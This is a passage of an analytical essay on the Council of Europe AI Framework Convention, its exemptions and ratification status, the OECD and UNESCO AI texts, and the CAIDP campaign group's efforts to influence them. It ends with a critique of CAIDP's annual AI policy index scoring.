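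The result is weaker than what CAIDP wanted but stronger than the American proposal of 2023. The explanatory report says that "addressing risks is not merely acknowledging those risks" and that the drafters expect states that choose the second option to develop their approach over time. The treaty sets no deadline for this.

### A company's hiring tool

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to rank job applicants, and the software gives lower scores to women who have taken career breaks.

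In a state that chooses the first option, the government must have measures to protect equality and to assess and reduce the risks of such software. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, as this one probably could, someone must document how it works and is used. Rejected applicants must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest the decision. However, an applicant could not rely on the treaty alone and would need a national law or procedure that put these duties into practice.

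A state that chooses the second option could publish a voluntary code for employers and rely on its existing law against sex discrimination. The applicant could still sue under that law, but the treaty would not require the state to make sure she could find out how the software had ranked her. Without that information she might never discover the bias.

If a city council hired a recruitment firm that used the same software, the full treaty would apply in both states, because the firm would be acting for a public authority.

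The two options may differ less in practice than on paper. The explanatory report says even a state applying the full treaty can meet some of its duties through guidance and other non-binding measures. That state must still address each duty in the treaty, while a state that takes the second option can choose its own approach.

### National security, defence and research

CAIDP and its allies also disagreed with the governments over national security. In September 2023 civil society groups proposed two solutions, which CAIDP publicised. The treaty could leave national security out of its text, or it could allow restrictions on particular rights for national security reasons, if those restrictions were lawful, necessary and proportionate.

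Under Article 3(2), a state does not have to apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whoever carries them out. These activities must still respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. So an intelligence agency that used AI to search private messages would remain bound by any human rights treaties its government had joined, but not by the AI convention's rules on documentation, risk assessment and oversight.

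The exemption does not cover ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Nor does it cover systems built for both security and other purposes when they are used for the other purposes. But the phrase "related to" is broad, and the treaty creates no court to check a government's claim to the exemption. The Assembly wanted to replace the exemption with a right to restrict the treaty where "necessary", which would have required governments to justify each restriction.

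The treaty excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. CAIDP's side therefore had little chance of removing it, although Ævarsdóttir proposed deleting it too.

The research exemption covers systems that are not yet available for use. It does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For example, a laboratory could train a face recognition model without coming under the treaty, but the treaty would probably apply if the laboratory tested the model on passers-by in a public square. Once a developer releases a system, the treaty should in principle cover its design and development as well.

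### Reactions to the final text

CAIDP Europe said in a statement that CAIDP was disappointed with the treatment of companies and concerned about the exemptions for security and defence. CAIDP still recognised "the significance of the outcome". This was reasonable even though CAIDP had lost on both of its main demands, because rejecting the treaty would have left it with no binding international text to build on.

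The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the treaty in a unanimous opinion in April 2024, but called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole". It urged all Council of Europe members to apply the treaty fully to the private sector. According to CAIDP, Karine Caunes of CAIDP Europe asked the Committee of Ministers to adopt the Assembly's recommendations. The treaty's articles contain none of the amendments in Ævarsdóttir's report, which included protection for whistleblowers, a duty to protect health and the environment, and a reference to human review of AI decisions.

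The European Data Protection Supervisor, whose office was part of the EU's delegation, had already warned that the treaty could be a "missed opportunity". In a statement on the day the last session opened, EDPS (2024) criticised the draft for its general wording and for not banning any use of AI. It suggested following the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, which has a protocol against human cloning. The negotiators did not do so, and Article 16 only requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

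Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger text, also thought the treaty fell short. But he expected the conference of participating governments to strengthen it over time, as he said similar bodies had done for the treaties on data protection and cybercrime.

Rotenberg's 2025 article, published for the American Society of International Law, is more favourable. It presents the two options for companies as alternative ways to comply and does not repeat CAIDP's objections. Rotenberg took part in the negotiations and was campaigning for ratification, so his article is better evidence of CAIDP's position than of the treaty's quality. He does see a practical difficulty in the EU and the Council of Europe now regulating the same technology with different memberships and mandates.

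### The campaign for ratification

When the treaty opened for signature in September 2024, Hickok acknowledged that "we did not achieve all the outcomes we believe are necessary" and urged states to sign and ratify it quickly. CAIDP says it started a project to monitor the treaty's progress and gathered statements of support from academics, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Virginia Dignum. The president of the International Bar Association also endorsed the treaty.

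CAIDP then invited the public to add their names through its *Endorse the AI Treaty!* page. In July 2026, the page's list of public endorsements still contained only blank template entries. Either few people had responded or CAIDP had not updated the page.

Twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Fifteen of the states are Council of Europe members, and the other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. All five governments that had threatened not to sign therefore signed after the compromise, but none had ratified the treaty.

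Only the EU had ratified the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU completed its ratification on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty was not in force at the start of December 2026. It needed four more ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four states had ratified in the last week of October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

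Three parties had declared how they would deal with companies. Norway chose to apply the treaty's principles and duties to them. Ukraine, also a Council of Europe member, chose "other appropriate measures" despite the Assembly's appeal. The EU said it would apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute. The supermarket's job applicants will therefore have to wait until December 2027, when the Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software start to apply.

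## The OECD Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation: holding governments to non-binding promises

A government can endorse the OECD AI Principles or the UNESCO Recommendation and then do nothing, because neither text is binding. CAIDP has tried to make that harder by reminding governments of what they endorsed and grading them on it every year.

### What the texts ask for

The OECD text has ten principles. Five apply to anyone who develops or runs an AI system. The system should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be explainable and work safely, and someone should be answerable for it. The other five are for governments, which should invest in research, support the data and computing that AI needs, adapt their rules, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally. The principles do not ban any use of AI. By December 2023, 46 governments had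 endorsed them, according to an OECD (2024) report to its ministers.

The UNESCO Recommendation is longer and more specific than the OECD Principles. It has ten principles and chapters on eleven policy areas, including health, education, gender and the environment. It asks governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems and to leave life-and-death decisions to humans.

The UNESCO Recommendation also states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This covers companies as well as governments and makes no exception for the police, so on paper it goes further than the EU's bans. But the text defines neither practice, and the word "should" leaves governments free to ignore it. China, whose social credit schemes campaigners often cite as a warning, was among the member states that adopted the Recommendation.

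### Who helped to write them

More than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups worked on the OECD principles from 2018 to February 2019. Rotenberg, who later founded CAIDP, was one of them.

In March 2020, four months before CAIDP began, UNESCO appointed 24 experts to draft its recommendation. Governments negotiated the text in 2021. CAIDP could have taken part in the later stages, but there is no record that it did, and no title on its list of statements mentions UNESCO. In their 2021 article, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg only welcomed the draft.

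CAIDP's documented work on the UNESCO Recommendation consists of promoting it after its adoption. CAIDP has urged countries to carry it out, and Hickok said in Carnegie Council's *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* that CAIDP advises UNESCO. Gabriela Ramos, who was responsible for the social and human sciences at UNESCO, called UNESCO a proud partner of CAIDP. By July 2026 she was on CAIDP's board.

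### What CAIDP asked the OECD, the G20 and the G7

CAIDP sent the OECD a statement on classifying AI systems on 30 June 2021, the last day of a public consultation. The OECD was designing a framework to help governments compare the risks of different systems based on the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and its output. It named CAIDP among 22 contributors of "particularly noteworthy" written comments, alongside Intel, Lenovo and the Canadian government, and said it had made significant revisions in response to the consultation. This is good evidence that OECD staff read CAIDP's statement, but the OECD did not attribute particular changes to particular contributors, so it doesn't show that they adopted any of it.

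CAIDP's comments on AI risks, dated 1 October 2024, were probably a reply to the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which closed that day. The consultation concerned when an advanced system becomes dangerous enough to need extra precautions. Only 45 participants responded, according to an OECD meeting summary (2025), so a single contribution may have received more attention than usual.

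Neither statement can explain the May 2024 revision of the principles, because the first was about a different document and the second came five months too late. The OECD prepared the revision mainly from its regular survey of national policies and a questionnaire to government delegates.

The revision moved parts of the text closer to CAIDP's positions. It put the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy into the heading of a principle previously called "human-centred values and fairness", although most of those words were already in the text below it. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. This resembles the shutdown duty in the Universal Guidelines for AI, but the OECD said it made the change to deal with harm and undesired behaviour throughout a system's life. Other additions covered disinformation,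 misuse and responsible business conduct. No document links these changes to CAIDP.

CAIDP asked more of the G20, whose leaders had in 2019 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. CAIDP's *G20 and Artificial Intelligence* includes a 2021 letter asking for a strong statement against algorithmic bias, "red lines" against practices such as social scoring and remote biometric identification, and rules for government purchasing of AI. CAIDP sent it on 27 October, four days before the leaders issued their declaration in Rome. In the declaration's passage on AI, the leaders promised to carry out the existing principles and consider the needs of small businesses. The passage contained no red lines or statement on bias, and a letter sent so late had little chance of changing that. In 2023 CAIDP repeated its call for red lines and added predictive policing and lethal autonomous weapons to the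 list.

In February 2023, CAIDP asked the G7 to set "actionable standards to measure progress" towards AI policies that respect rights and democracy. CAIDP's *G7 and Artificial Intelligence* reproduces what the G7 leaders said about digital technology that May. They started talks on generative AI and accepted that members' policies might differ, but they set no such standards. In February 2026, CAIDP asked the G7 for mandatory human rights impact assessments and for a way to end government use of AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

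### How the index turns policies into scores

CAIDP had already begun its own annual index of progress towards democratic AI policies. The first edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), covers 30 countries and lists Kisselburgh among the 23 members of its research team. This is the clearest record of her research for CAIDP. The team discussed draft country reports every week and spent several sessions on the scoring method, but nothing shows which countries or questions she worked on.

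Germany ranked first in that edition. Hickok was chairing CAIDP by the time it released the next edition in early 2022, according to Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index 2021* (2022), so Kisselburgh had probably held the post before then.

The 2026 edition covers 90 countries. Researchers use public documents to judge each country on twelve metrics, and CAIDP then places it in one of five tiers. Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, puts Canada in the top tier but doesn't give its points. The example below therefore assumes each metric is worth one point, with half a point for a partial result. Canada gets five full points based on public facts and scoring decisions CAIDP announced in its 2023 edition. The example simply assumes half a point for each of the other seven.

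| Metric | What decides the answer | Canada's points in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the OECD AI Principles | A formal act | 1 |
| Implemented the OECD AI Principles | Researchers' judgement | 1 |
| Endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | A formal act | 1 |
| Implemented the Declaration | Freedom House's rating of the country | 1 |
| Public participation in AI policy | Researchers' judgement | 0.5 (assumed) |
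| AI policy documents accessible | Mostly checkable | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Independent AI agency | Law, and a judgement of independence | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Public participation (listed again, probably by mistake) | Researchers' judgement | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Algorithmic transparency | Law, and a judgement of its strength | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Endorsed the AI convention | A formal act | 1 |
| Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation | Researchers' judgement | 0.5 (assumed) |
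| Endorsed guidance on AI and privacy | A formal act | 0.5 (assumed) |
| **Total** | | **8.5 out of 12** |

Canada's total would fall to 5 if it scored zero on the seven assumed metrics and rise to 12 if it received full marks on them. The OECD and UNESCO texts account for three of the twelve metrics, or a quarter of the possible points if all metrics count equally. Four metrics reward endorsement alone, so a government could earn a third of the points without changing any laws.

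CAIDP recognised this problem from the start. "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much", Rotenberg wrote in the first edition. Scoring the two separately was sensible because it shows when a government has made a promise and not kept it, although implementation remains just as hard to measure.

### How far to trust the scores

Rotenberg says the index relies on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments", which fairly describes the endorsement metrics but not the whole index. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) gave Canada, France, Japan and South Korea top scores for implementing the OECD principles because those countries had been central to developing and implementing them. But a country can lead negotiations abroad and still do little at home. The same edition based the human rights score on whether Freedom House, an American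 organisation, rates a country "Free", "Partly Free" or "Not Free". This makes the scoring more consistent, but the rating covers political and civil freedom in general, not AI specifically.

Even deciding whether a country has endorsed an agreement can require interpretation. In his slides, Rotenberg counts 45 countries that had signed or ratified the AI convention, but only 20 states had signed in their own right by October 2026. His figure probably includes every EU member because the EU signed. If the index uses the same method, Greece could get credit for a treaty its own government has not signed.

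Canada's place in the top tier raises another doubt. The slides list its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among its strengths, marked "in progress", but elsewhere report that the bill failed. They also leave South Korea out of the top tier, although it was among the leaders in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) and the slides cite its AI law as a sign of progress. The slides don't explain this, though the full report may.

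The endorsement metrics don't capture whether a government later abandons its commitments. Rotenberg puts the United States in the third tier, which he calls a significant downgrade, and writes that the Trump administration has "effectively abandoned its commitments" under the OECD principles and the AI convention. But the country would keep its points for endorsing the principles and signing the treaty unless CAIDP manually removed them. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US’s ranking in global AI policy index*, suggests that state laws may have helped the country's position, so a score meant to describe national policy may partly reflect the laws of states such as California.

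Another difficulty is that CAIDP campaigns for some of the things it scores. It urges governments to sign the AI convention and gives them credit for signing. It also asks governments to consult civil society, and Rotenberg says that a country that excludes civil society can't reach the top tier. These are reasonable tests of democratic policy, but CAIDP benefits when governments meet them. A government that believed binding rules were premature could respect human rights and still lose points for disagreeing with CAIDP.

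Much of the published praise comes from people with ties to CAIDP. Ramos later joined its board, and Wonki Min had already served on it. Pam Dixon, director of the World Privacy Forum, was a contributor when her organisation published *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022). The documented criticism also comes from inside the process. Reviewers asked for more detail on human rights and more coverage of immigration and criminal justice, and CAIDP promised in its 2023 edition to address these subjects in the next one. CAIDP has not had to answer any published outside critique of its scoring.

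The official alternatives to CAIDP's rankings depend heavily on what governments report about themselves. The OECD (2026) offers a self-assessment in which officials tick "planned", "in progress" or "implemented" for each policy. In its 2024 report, the OECD concluded that governments were carrying out the principles, based partly on the 850 policy initiatives they had reported. But a government can announce a strategy and never fund it. CAIDP's researchers can at least contradict a government, and their country reports cite thousands of references, so readers can check the evidence. Those reports are more useful than the rankings. CAIDP could make the rankings more credible by having two teams score each country separately and publishing how often they agree.

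### Are voluntary promises enough?

Governments can agree on non-binding texts quickly. The OECD went from convening its experts to adopting the principles in about a year, while the AI convention took five years from the first study to adoption and has yet to take effect. Governments will also accept stronger language when it isn't legally binding. The UNESCO Recommendation rejects social scoring and mass surveillance outright, while the convention bans neither.

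Voluntary texts can also influence later laws. The EU AI Act and the AI convention both use the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, and Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom have drawn on the OECD principles in their own policies. This is the best evidence that the principles matter, although governments can adopt a definition more easily than they can accept an obligation.

CAIDP wants both non-binding and binding agreements. In its 2023 edition, it told countries to start carrying out the UNESCO Recommendation and to establish a binding convention. It distrusts voluntary wording even in documents that support a law. In its comments on the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, CAIDP counted 30 uses of phrases like "are encouraged" and asked for firm requirements instead.

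CAIDP is right that a promise without a remedy does little for someone harmed by an AI system. A person wrongly arrested because of a face recognition match can't sue over a breach of the UNESCO Recommendation. But making an agreement binding doesn't help if governments refuse to join it. The United States endorsed the OECD principles and signed the AI convention, but according to CAIDP it has since abandoned both. More than a hundred governments have accepted none of the four agreements except the UNESCO Recommendation.
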